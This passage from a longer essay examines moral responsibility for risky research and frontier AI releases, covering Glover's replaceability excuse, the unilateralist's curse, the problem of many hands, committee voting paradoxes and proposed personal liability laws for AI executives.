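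Voluntary restraint by scientists has mostly been temporary, and what followed depended on who acted during the pause. In the 1974 letter, scientists asked the NIH to take over, and within two years it had, with rules and a budget to back them. The flu researchers' pause was followed by government reviews, which officials have revised several times. Nothing enforceable replaced the embryo moratorium until after someone had broken it. None of these cases shows scientists permanently giving up, on their own authority, a line of work that was both feasible and very profitable.

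People who take over a policy of restraint can also want something different from those who asked for it. Szilard and Pegram kept the carbon measurement from the Germans in 1940. The army then took control of the secrecy, and in 1945 Groves used it to keep Szilard's petition from the president.

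## How should other people's readiness to act affect one person's choice?

Joliot published his neutron count in April 1939 partly because he thought other laboratories were about to publish theirs. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI models possible, gave a similar reason for his whole career. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

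Hinton was appealing to replaceability, the claim that one person's refusal changes little because someone else would do the same work. If he is right, other people's readiness to act makes going ahead easier to defend. But other people's ability to act can also count against going ahead, because when many people could take a risky step and only one wants to, that person may be the one who has misjudged it most.

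### The chemist's excuse

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper first published in English in 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) imagines a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but he believes, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that a hired killer could give the same excuse, since somebody can always be found for that job too, and few people would accept it from him. Yet anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as Glover does, will find the excuse hard to answer.

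Glover separates the excuse that someone else would have acted anyway from a weaker one, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the whole village goes hungry again, though no villager can notice what any one bandit took. Glover concludes that someone who contributes an unnoticeable share of a harm is still responsible for that share, which he calls the principle of divisibility. A researcher at a large lab therefore can't excuse his contribution by saying it was tiny, though he can still argue that someone else would have made it.

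Two later philosophers built on cases like this one. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), replaced the bandits with a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), considered the odds that a single act triggers harm. If a shop orders another 25 chickens after every 25 it sells, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average his purchase still causes one chicken's death.

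Neither Parfit's reply nor Kagan's fully applies to the chemist. Parfit counts a group as having done harm together only if the harm would not have happened had they all acted differently. Because other chemists are waiting for the jobs, it would have happened anyway. Kagan's reply requires some chance that one person's act makes the difference, and Glover's example assumes there is none, though in real laboratories there often is.

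Glover doesn't think it helps to reply to the chemist, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. He borrows the philosopher David Lyons's point that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but if every scientist did so only when an equally able colleague would otherwise have taken the job, the world would have the same weapons as before.

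Glover finds more promise in the side effects of refusing. The chemist could do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might never have done. If he refuses on principle, he makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when a small party's votes persuade more people that it is worth voting for. But he concedes that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no standing in his field, a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting.

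The objection from complicity is that this weighing misses the point, because a person should not take part in something evil, whatever others do. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that a brave man's simple step is to take no part in the lie. Bernard Williams defended a related idea about integrity with the story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams thought it far from obvious that he should. Glover replies that a man who won't shoot one captive to save nineteen others gives his own virtue too much weight. He adds that we may admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

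Glover's reply succeeds in the traveller's case but not in the chemist's. When the traveller refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. When the chemist refuses and an equally good replacement steps in, nobody is worse off except perhaps the chemist, so he can reasonably refuse just to avoid complicity. If he accepts, he still bears backward-looking responsibility for what he did, even though the harm would have happened without him, as does each of the two assassins who shot the mayor.

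Fairness may give a scientist another reason to refuse. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop pushing a car if others then have to push harder, but not to skip a vote that makes no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, objects that people who care about fairness mind when someone doesn't do his part, even if this adds nothing to anyone else's burden. On that view, a scientist who leaves it to his colleagues to refuse treats them unfairly, even if his refusal would have stopped nothing.

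### What a refusal is worth

We can estimate how much a refusal achieves by multiplying the harm the work will do by the chance that the refusal prevents the work, then adding the value of any delay. Suppose a project will do 1,000 units of harm, and each month of delay is worth 10 units because other people use the time to prepare. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| | Junior researcher | Lab head |
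|---|---|---|
| Chance that refusing stops the work | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harm avoided by stopping it | 1 | 50 |
| Average delay | 3 days | 6 months |
| Value of the delay | 1 | 60 |
| **Total value of refusing** | **2** | **110** |

The junior researcher's refusal is worth 2 units, which he could easily outweigh by doing something useful in the job or by supporting a family. The lab head's is worth 55 times as much, and more than half of that comes from delay. People who say "somebody else would have" usually have only the chance of stopping the work in mind. But a replacement who arrives six months later isn't a perfect replacement. (Delay can also have a negative value, if the work would cure people who are waiting.)

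When someone has rare skills, their refusal to do the work is more likely to make a difference and to cause a longer delay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* wrote that Hinton was one of the few people who could not use the excuse that somebody else would have done it. That seems too strong. Other researchers had independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that he helped popularize in the 1980s, and somebody would very probably have shown what it could do. But few researchers kept working on neural networks during the decades when most of the field had given up on them. Without Hinton, the same results might have come years later, and that delay could matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the world is short of time to prepare.

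Authority also matters because a senior person's refusal has more effect. When a junior researcher refuses a task, his manager gives it to the next person, but when a lab head refuses, a whole organisation stops or changes direction, and his rivals notice. Glover similarly says that if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refuses to join in, others may follow, whereas most people's refusals attract little attention.

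Whether the excuse is accurate also depends on how many people use it. Suppose a project needs ten specialists and only fifteen people in the world qualify. The project can go ahead after five refusals, but a sixth stops it. If each of the other fourteen has a 10% chance of refusing, there is less than a 1% chance that exactly five of them will, so the fifteenth person can truthfully say that his refusal would almost certainly change nothing. If each has a 30% chance of refusing, his refusal has about a 20% chance of stopping the project. The excuse was accurate in the first case largely because the others accepted it too. Kagan's point about odds applies here. Glover's point about spirals does too, because a public refusal may make the next one more likely.

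### The careful lab

Lab heads usually claim that a replacement would do the work worse, rather than equally well, and that a careful lab at the frontier is better than a careless one. On this view, their position is like the traveller's rather than the chemist's, because other people would suffer if they refused the work.

The calculation should also include the extra harm that less careful people would do if they led the work instead. Suppose the harm would rise by a fifth without this lab head, from 1,000 units to 1,200. There is a 95% chance that the work goes on without him, so refusing would add an average of 190 units of harm and prevent only 110, and he should stay. If the other numbers stay the same, he should stay whenever his rivals would do more than about 12% more harm than he would.

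The reasoning is sound, but it requires a comparison that nobody can make to within 12%, least of all someone whose fortune and reputation depend on the answer. Every lab head can also make the same argument. At most one of five lab heads can be right that the other four are less careful, yet all five could stay in the race for that reason.

The estimated delay of 6 months may also be wrong. A strong competitor makes everyone else hurry, and if the lab head's departure slowed the whole field by more than 14 months, leaving would again be the better choice. Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, meant to set up a more careful lab, but they also added a competitor.

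Outside assessors could help by giving every lab's models the same tests and comparing how often the models misbehave, how easily users get round their safeguards and how quickly the labs report incidents. Historians of the industry could check whether rivals copied a lab's safety measures within months, and whether those rivals also brought forward their own releases in response to that lab's. The most telling evidence is what a lab does when caution means losing something, such as a customer or its position relative to rivals, because a record of being careful only when little was at stake doesn't give much reason to expect the same under pressure.

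### The unilateralist's curse

The other people in the story have so far been willing to act, but now suppose they could act and have chosen not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the work is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows about it.

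In their model a number of people, *N*, can each take a certain step alone. The step has a true value to the world, *V*\*, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it, makes a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly judges it to be good. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one person does is

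1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 5%, a person acting alone gets it right 19 times out of 20. With ten such people, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. A 5% error rate is also quite low. Suppose people's errors follow a bell curve and the harm of the step is only as large as one standard deviation of those errors (a measure of their typical size). Each person then has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four people the chance that at least one takes the step is about 50%.

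Everyone in the model is careful and wants what is best for all, and their estimates are correct on average. But the most optimistic person decides for the rest, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Bostrom and his colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the prize is worth. The problem is much smaller for steps that really are good, because somebody will probably act even if several people are too cautious.

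Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm and would be a touch of home. Many people before him could have done the same. He Jiankui likewise went ahead with edited embryos when others in his field had the skills but held back.

Experiments suggest that people do fall for the curse, though not always. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers and doctors. People often acted when their own information made a step look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this made them less likely to act too readily when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The same fear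 might restrain the heads of frontier labs, who are few and talk constantly about the stakes, but believing that somebody else would have acted anyway could easily weaken it.

In many fields the curse does little damage because institutions catch the mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who should pass on a promising malaria drug despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to find them. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who are more optimistic than everyone else. In Armstrong's view the curse matters most with small risks of disaster, poor regulation and new technologies, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three.

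### When judgments are not independent

The 40% figure applies when the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that someone wrongly acts stays at 5% regardless of the group's size. Real groups fall in between. If the ten share a single judgment half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance is about 23%.

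When people base their judgments on the same evidence, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but their restraint is also less informative. Suppose a lab head thinks publishing a method is equally likely to be good or bad. His own review, of a kind that is right 75% of the time, favours publishing, which moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour. He then learns that four rivals had the same method and withheld it after equally reliable reviews. If all the reviews were independent, each rival's decision divides the odds by three, leaving them at 27 to 1 against. If the four rivals all relied on one consultant's report, it counts only once and the odds return to even. If they withheld the method for commercial reasons, their restraint is not evidence about the danger.

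A shared bias is worse than a shared source. If the people who can take a step all lean towards optimism, each is more likely to be wrong, and if each person's chance of error rises from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of ten acts rises to 80%. This bias is likely at the frontier of a dangerous science because the pessimists leave. Kate Adamala, for example, gave up her work towards a mirror cell, so a survey of the scientists closest to building one would miss her.

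### Deferring to the others

Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under it, a person who is acting for the common good and could take a step alone should become less willing to take it, by just enough that the group no longer takes such steps too often. They offer several ways to follow the principle.

Before acting, a person can talk to the others who could also act. This may bring out a fact that one of them has missed, but it takes time, they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. If scientists had created an airborne form of HIV, for example, they couldn't ask the public whether to publish the discovery without revealing what it was.

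Someone who can't consult the others can still correct his own estimate. He should ask what the step would be worth if he were the most optimistic person able to take it, since that is when his decision matters. In the simplest version of the model, where both true values and errors follow a standard bell curve, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. *The Unilateralist’s Curse, An Explanation* applies this to a person who has a blueprint for human-level AI and is afraid to mention it to anyone. If others probably have the blueprint too and haven't used it, they probably have a good reason.

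This kind of reasoning can lead back to where it started. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes a scientist who wants to publish a risky paper. If someone else will publish anyway, his choice changes nothing, so he should decide as though nobody else will. But if nobody else will, they must all think it a bad idea, so he should keep quiet. The others can work this out too, and if they would all keep quiet whatever they thought, he learns nothing from their silence and is back to his own judgment. They can avoid this problem if each acts on a favourable judgment only some of the time. With fifteen people whose judgments are right 75% of the time, and with a good outcome and a bad one equally likely at the start, each should act on a favourable judgment just under 15% of the time, though the results for the group are still poor.

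| What the fifteen people do | A harmful step goes ahead | Nobody takes a good step |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on his own judgment | 99% | almost never |
| Each acts on a favourable judgment just under 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| All abide by a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the danger, but a vote nearly removes it if people's judgments are independent, because it uses everyone's information instead of only the most optimistic person's. So Bostrom and his colleagues also suggest that people defer in what they do while keeping their own opinions. They can obey existing laws and customs, if those already restrain lone action. They can also hold a vote and abide by it or, if that is impossible, follow the result they would expect. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, since height is unrelated to optimism.

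It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to take the step leaves out people like Adamala and everyone a mistake would harm. If five lab heads voted on a risky release, the most optimistic of them would not decide alone, but all five would still be people who had chosen to build the technology.

### One person can also block a good step

When a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic person can block it. Bostrom and his colleagues cite the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly veto its resolutions. If a good agreement needs ten labs, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement fails about 40% of the time.

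A pause in AI research puts each lab in this position, because a lab that continues alone both takes the risky step and ruins the agreement. Joliot did both when he published. A lab head who follows the principle of conformity should therefore doubt his judgment if he is the only one who thinks a step is safe enough to take, and also if he is the only one who thinks a pause is not worth joining.

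### When the majority is wrong

Critics of the principle say that it would have stopped many of the people we now admire. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, cites an admission by Bostrom and his colleagues that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them.

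They offer several answers. People may remember the lone rebels who were right better than the ones who were wrong. The imaginary vote could include the American public, who might well have wanted the papers published. And scholars of earlier centuries may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone, whereas modern scientists win prizes for being first. That last answer is plausible for AI, where being first also brings in money. But it means that applying the principle requires first judging whether people in a given field are too timid or too bold, and people will disagree about that too.

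Deference can also hide the evidence that a majority is wrong. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who keep receiving private information and see each other's actions but not each other's information. They can all keep making the same wrong choice because no one's private doubts become strong enough to make them choose differently, and the others can't see those doubts until someone does. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* says that agreement is most valuable among people who don't usually agree, and that a group needs members who seriously consider that the group may be wrong.

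This is a good argument for open dissent, which the principle allows. The scientist who wants to publish the airborne HIV can argue with his colleagues for as long as he likes, provided he doesn't publish it. The argument is weaker as a defense of irreversible acts, because nobody can undo them if the majority turns out to be right.

Ellsberg's case raises a different problem because the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and the officials who kept the secret had their own reasons for keeping it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, worried about a criminal cartel whose bosses each believe that they serve the common good. Society is better off if the bosses act on their own judgment and fall out. A group of lab heads that agreed never to act without one another would be safer in one respect, but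 it would also be harder for outsiders to break up.

### Going ahead or stopping

The replaceability argument and the unilateralist's curse seldom both apply in full to the same decision. If rivals are already doing the work, a lab head can say with some truth that it will continue without him, and his own optimism doesn't determine whether the world runs the risk. If rivals could do the work but have held back, the curse applies, and it is doubtful that somebody else would do it, since nobody has so far. He can't consistently defend a release by claiming both that others would certainly have made it and that only his company had the courage to.

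The curse affects some of a frontier lab's decisions more than others. When a lab trains a model slightly larger than the ones its rivals are training, the curse gives its head little reason to hesitate, and he has to work out what refusing would achieve. When a lab could publish the weights of a model that every rival of similar strength keeps private, he should suspect his own judgment. The hard cases are those in which nobody else has acted only because nobody else can yet. The head of the leading lab is often in that position, and he can't learn much from the restraint of people who have never had the choice, though he could ask them what they would do.

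The unilateralist's curse gives a lab head hardly any reason to avoid stopping alone, because a lab that stops doesn't force its judgment on anyone. Every other lab can continue. The case against stopping alone has to be that others would do the work anyway, so stopping would achieve little or would leave the work to less careful people. Stopping by mistake is also less permanent than publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo. A lab head who stops wrongly loses time and money, and perhaps a lead he can't win back, and patients may wait longer for a cure, but someone else can still do the work later.

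The puzzled scientist in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reasoned that his choice matters only if nobody else would act. A lab head can likewise ask whether he would still think a step right if he knew that no one else would take it. If he would, he doesn't need Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. If he wouldn't, his whole defence is a prediction about other people, and he ought to be able to say which people he means and whether anyone has asked them to wait. Joliot had far fewer competitors than he believed, and one of them, Szilard, had written to him to suggest that they all hold back.

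## When a laboratory decides, which of its people are responsible?

When Joliot refused to withhold his results in 1939, he spoke for a small team. A frontier lab employs thousands of people. By the time its head approves a release, some of them have chosen the training data, others have designed the safety tests, and someone has written the summary he reads before deciding. If the model then helps a user do serious harm, each of these people can blame someone else.

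### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in 1980, in an article about government officials. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought people usually make one of two mistakes. They hold the person at the top responsible for everything, or they blame the organisation as a whole. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing what went wrong below him, and he may cut off further inquiry by announcing that he takes full responsibility. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy publicly accepted the blame and his approval rating went up. Blaming the whole organisation treats an employee who protested the same as one who covered things up.

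Thompson preferred to examine people one at a time. In his view, officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. A tester who hides a failed test may therefore be more to blame than the lab head who relied on the tester's report. That changes if the lab head had reason to doubt the report or had let people know he didn't want bad news.

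Later writers separated two problems that Thompson's phrase can cover. In the first, outsiders can't find out who did what. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, thin testing and a slow response to complaints all contributed, and better records would have helped to sort them out. In the second, called a responsibility void, a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Even perfect records would show that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, although the group caused a harm it should have prevented.

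Philosophers disagree about how common real voids are. Braham and van Hees argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that others had been too quick to find them. In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they hold a person responsible for an outcome if he can plan and tell right from wrong, his conduct helped cause the outcome, and he had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to help cause it. Suppose a board votes 7 to 2 to release a dangerous model. No single yes vote made the difference, since the motion would still have passed 6 to 3 if one member had switched. But any five yes votes were enough to pass it, and each of the seven was a necessary part of some group of five. So all seven helped cause the release, and all seven could have voted no. On this account, the fact that the others would have passed the motion anyway doesn't excuse any of them.

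### Can a company itself be to blame?

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes. Almost 200 people died. The crewman whose job was to shut the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge showing whether they were closed. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the courts needed a guilty individual, and nobody's share of the guilt seemed to match the scale of the disaster. A manslaughter case against the company and several of its staff collapsed in 1990.

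In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the ferry to argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right, a view he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group is an agent if it has something that works like beliefs and goals, and can act on them. To be responsible, it also needs procedures for judging right and wrong and acting on those judgements, access to the relevant information, and control over its choices. A frontier lab with a board, a safety policy and a release process could meet all these conditions, while a crowd in a stampede meets none.

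A company acts only through people, so one might object that any responsibility it has must really be theirs. List replies that a person's cerebellum contributes to what he does, but the person is the one who acts. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a researcher, unlike a cerebellum, can refuse to cooperate or object in writing. Even if the release is the company's act, the researcher's contribution to it is still his own.

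List accepts this. He thinks members can be responsible for carrying out the group's decisions, for authorising them (as directors, shareholders and even regulators do), or for designing the organisation. He claims only that their individual shares need not add up to the group's responsibility. So in theory, blaming the company doesn't excuse its members.

Punishing a company can leave the people who made the decision unpunished. Shareholders pay the fine, and those people may have left by then. In 2007 the British Parliament responded to cases like the ferry by creating an offence of corporate manslaughter, which applies when the way senior managers ran an organisation was a substantial part of a gross failure that killed someone. But the same law bars courts from convicting any individual of helping to commit the offence. Prosecutors who want to convict a manager still have to prove that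 he personally committed manslaughter or broke some other law, as they had to in 1990.

List also suggests that governments should license a powerful organisation only if it can show that it is fit to be held responsible. He writes that a company as disorganised as the ferry operator would fail this test and should never have been running ferries.

### A committee that releases a model most of it opposes

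Suppose a lab has a three-person release committee. Its rule is to release a model only if the safeguards hold and the model is below a certain danger threshold. The members disagree.

| | Do the safeguards hold? | Is the model below the threshold? | Should the lab release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B** | Yes | No | No |
| **C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

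If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass by 2 to 1 and the committee releases the model, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. This needn't be rare. If members were equally likely to say yes or no to each condition, independently of one another, a majority would oppose three in eight approvals. If they said yes 80% of the time, it would be about one in eight.

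Suppose both judgements were wrong. A criminal group gets past the safeguards and uses an ability the tests had missed, and people die. A wanted the release and was wrong on both counts, so A has the most to answer for. But if A read the evidence carefully and it was misleading, A may not deserve blame, though A still owes the victims an explanation.

B and C can each say that they thought the release was a mistake, but it needed both their votes. If B had voted no on the safeguards, that condition would have failed because only A would have supported it. The same is true of C's vote on the threshold. Braham and van Hees would say that B should have considered voting no, whatever he believed about the safeguards. If strategic voting is a reasonable option, B and C are responsible too, so there is no responsibility void.

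It is a lot to ask a member of a safety committee to misreport his findings, because other people rely on them. If B reports that the safeguards fail when he thinks they work, engineers may spend months fixing the wrong thing. But B could have pointed out, without lying, that the committee was about to release a model that two of its three members considered unsafe. If he noticed this once the votes were in and kept quiet, he should answer for his silence. He has a much better defence if separate teams assessed the two conditions and he never saw C's vote. In that case, whoever designed the process has the most to explain.

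The void can't be complete with two conditions, because at least one member must support the release, but it can be with three. If we add the condition that the lab's security is good enough to stop anyone stealing the model, and B and C think it is but A doesn't, then all three conditions pass by 2 to 1 even though all three members oppose the release. List describes a similar case in court, where no judge thinks the defendant is liable for breach of contract but each step of the case against him has majority support.

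The committee could avoid this by also voting on the release. But it would then sometimes record that the safeguards work and the model is below the threshold, and still refuse to release it. List points out that a democratic group that follows the majority on each of several connected questions cannot be sure of staying consistent. For a safety committee, that inconsistency is usually a smaller problem than releasing a model nobody wanted to release.

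### Would one person in charge solve the problem?

Letting one person decide might seem simpler, and a theorem appears to support this. According to Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees proved that in settings like this committee's, any procedure that never leaves a gap in responsibility or fragments it must be a dictatorship.

Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different parts of it. Braham and van Hees give the example of a hiring committee, but a release decision with three options works the same way. One member votes to release the model to everyone, another to hold it back, and the chair to release it only to vetted customers. The vote is tied, so the chair's choice wins. The member who wanted a full release is responsible for the model leaving the lab, but not for keeping it from the public.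 The reverse is true of the member who wanted to hold it back, and the chair is responsible for both.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, so a yes-or-no vote can be an exception, provided the members believe their votes might count. It covers only individual responsibility, so holding the company responsible doesn't fill a gap. It shows only that a gap or a fragmented outcome is possible under the procedure, and most actual decisions might have neither. In the proof, a dictator is someone who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do.

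A chief executive who can order a full release, a limited one or none, whatever his staff advise, is a dictator over the release in this sense, and it will be clear who chose. But he is not a dictator over what happens next, because that depends on users and rival labs. The model also assumes that everyone involved has the relevant knowledge, so it doesn't cover a tester who hid a failure from him. And the theorem doesn't show that every dictatorship avoids gaps, or that dictatorship is a good idea. Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship, partly because it wastes what other people know. They would rather accept fragmented responsibility, even though it leaves people arguing over who bears how much.

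Jiang and Naumov argue that someone can be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome, which they call second-order responsibility. In their example, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms in the river will kill the fish. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what A has done. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible for the fish dying only if it could have guaranteed that they lived. If A dumps its waste, neither factory meets that test, because B can no longer save the fish, and A could never have been sure of saving them when B might have dumped its own waste. But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and B would have been responsible if they died. So A is responsible for the fact that neither factory is responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each participant acts once,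 in a fixed order, and the outcome breaks the rules, somebody is always responsible at some level.

This lets factory A off too lightly, since it released enough poison to kill the fish by itself. Braham and van Hees's definition would blame it directly. Second-order responsibility fits managers better. Jiang and Naumov mention the chair of an academic conference who assigns nobody to review a paper. No reviewer has failed to do his job, but the chair is responsible for that. A lab head is in the same position if he has one team certify the safeguards and another certify the danger level, and asks nobody to decide whether the model is safe to release. (Some reformers would attach a named person to every major decision for this reason.)

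### Executives who answer in court

American food and drug law has held managers to a similar standard for decades. In 1970 federal inspectors told Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, that its Philadelphia warehouse had rodents. The next year they found rodents in Baltimore too. They wrote to the company's president, John Park, and in 1972 they found rodents in Baltimore again. Park said he had asked about the problem and learned that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with it. A jury convicted him, and he had to pay a $250 fine.

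In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors must show that an executive's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct a violation and that he failed to do so, but they don't have to prove that he took part in it or even knew about it. He can argue in his defence that he was powerless.

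Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under it to misdemeanours over the drug's misleading marketing. They paid $34.5 million between them, and none went to prison. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son, who helped run it, to three months each in prison. The Food and Drug Administration said in 2010 that it wanted more such cases, but they have stayed uncommon.

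There is little good evidence on whether the doctrine has made companies more careful. Purdue is a discouraging example, because in 2020 its sister company, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to three felonies for conduct that began in 2007, the year of the executives' convictions. But we can't tell from one repeat offender how many other companies cleaned their warehouses because of Park's conviction.

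After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain introduced a more systematic way to hold senior bankers responsible. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is the problem of many hands used as a defence. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if they show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. (Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped this before the system started.) A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

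Fines under the British system have also been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then the head of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of another bank, TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. TSB itself had to pay £48.65 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, reviewed the system in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have reason to tell a regulator that its rules are working. Still, the written statements plausibly do more good than the fines. A manager who has signed for an area in advance can't easily say later that it was somebody else's, and he has a reason to ask awkward questions while there is still time to act on the answers.

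### Personal liability for AI

None of the main laws written for frontier AI makes a named executive personally liable. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers and the European Union's AI Act all penalize companies. The Park doctrine can't make executives liable either, because it requires an underlying offence, and no federal law makes it a crime to release an unsafe model.

Some broader laws come closer to holding individuals responsible. China's rules on generative AI refer violations to its general laws on cybersecurity and personal data, which let officials fine the manager directly in charge. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, lets the regulator require a company to name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted if the company fails to hand over information. Ordinary criminal law also applies to AI executives, so one who lied to investors about a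 safety test could be charged with fraud.

In September 2026 several members of the US Congress called for criminal penalties. Representative Ro Khanna responded to Amodei's essay on slowing AI development within hours, and The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes him as demanding "mandatory liability and criminal penalties" for companies whose AI does illegal things. The Frontier Act, a bill House members had introduced in July, already allowed for civil or criminal penalties against companies that defied its safety rules, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

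On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the harshest penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Anyone who tried to break or get round either could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, though it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). The prison term would apply to anyone, not only executives, so prosecutors would have to decide how far down a lab's hierarchy to bring charges. An engineer who kept a forbidden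 training run going overnight might be as guilty as the chief executive who ordered it, and much easier to catch.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, took a narrower approach at a hearing on 30 September. He wanted to treat AI agents as products and make their manufacturers pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he took no position on whether AI might wipe out humanity. He objected to company heads who talked about "the end of the world, but don't blame us".

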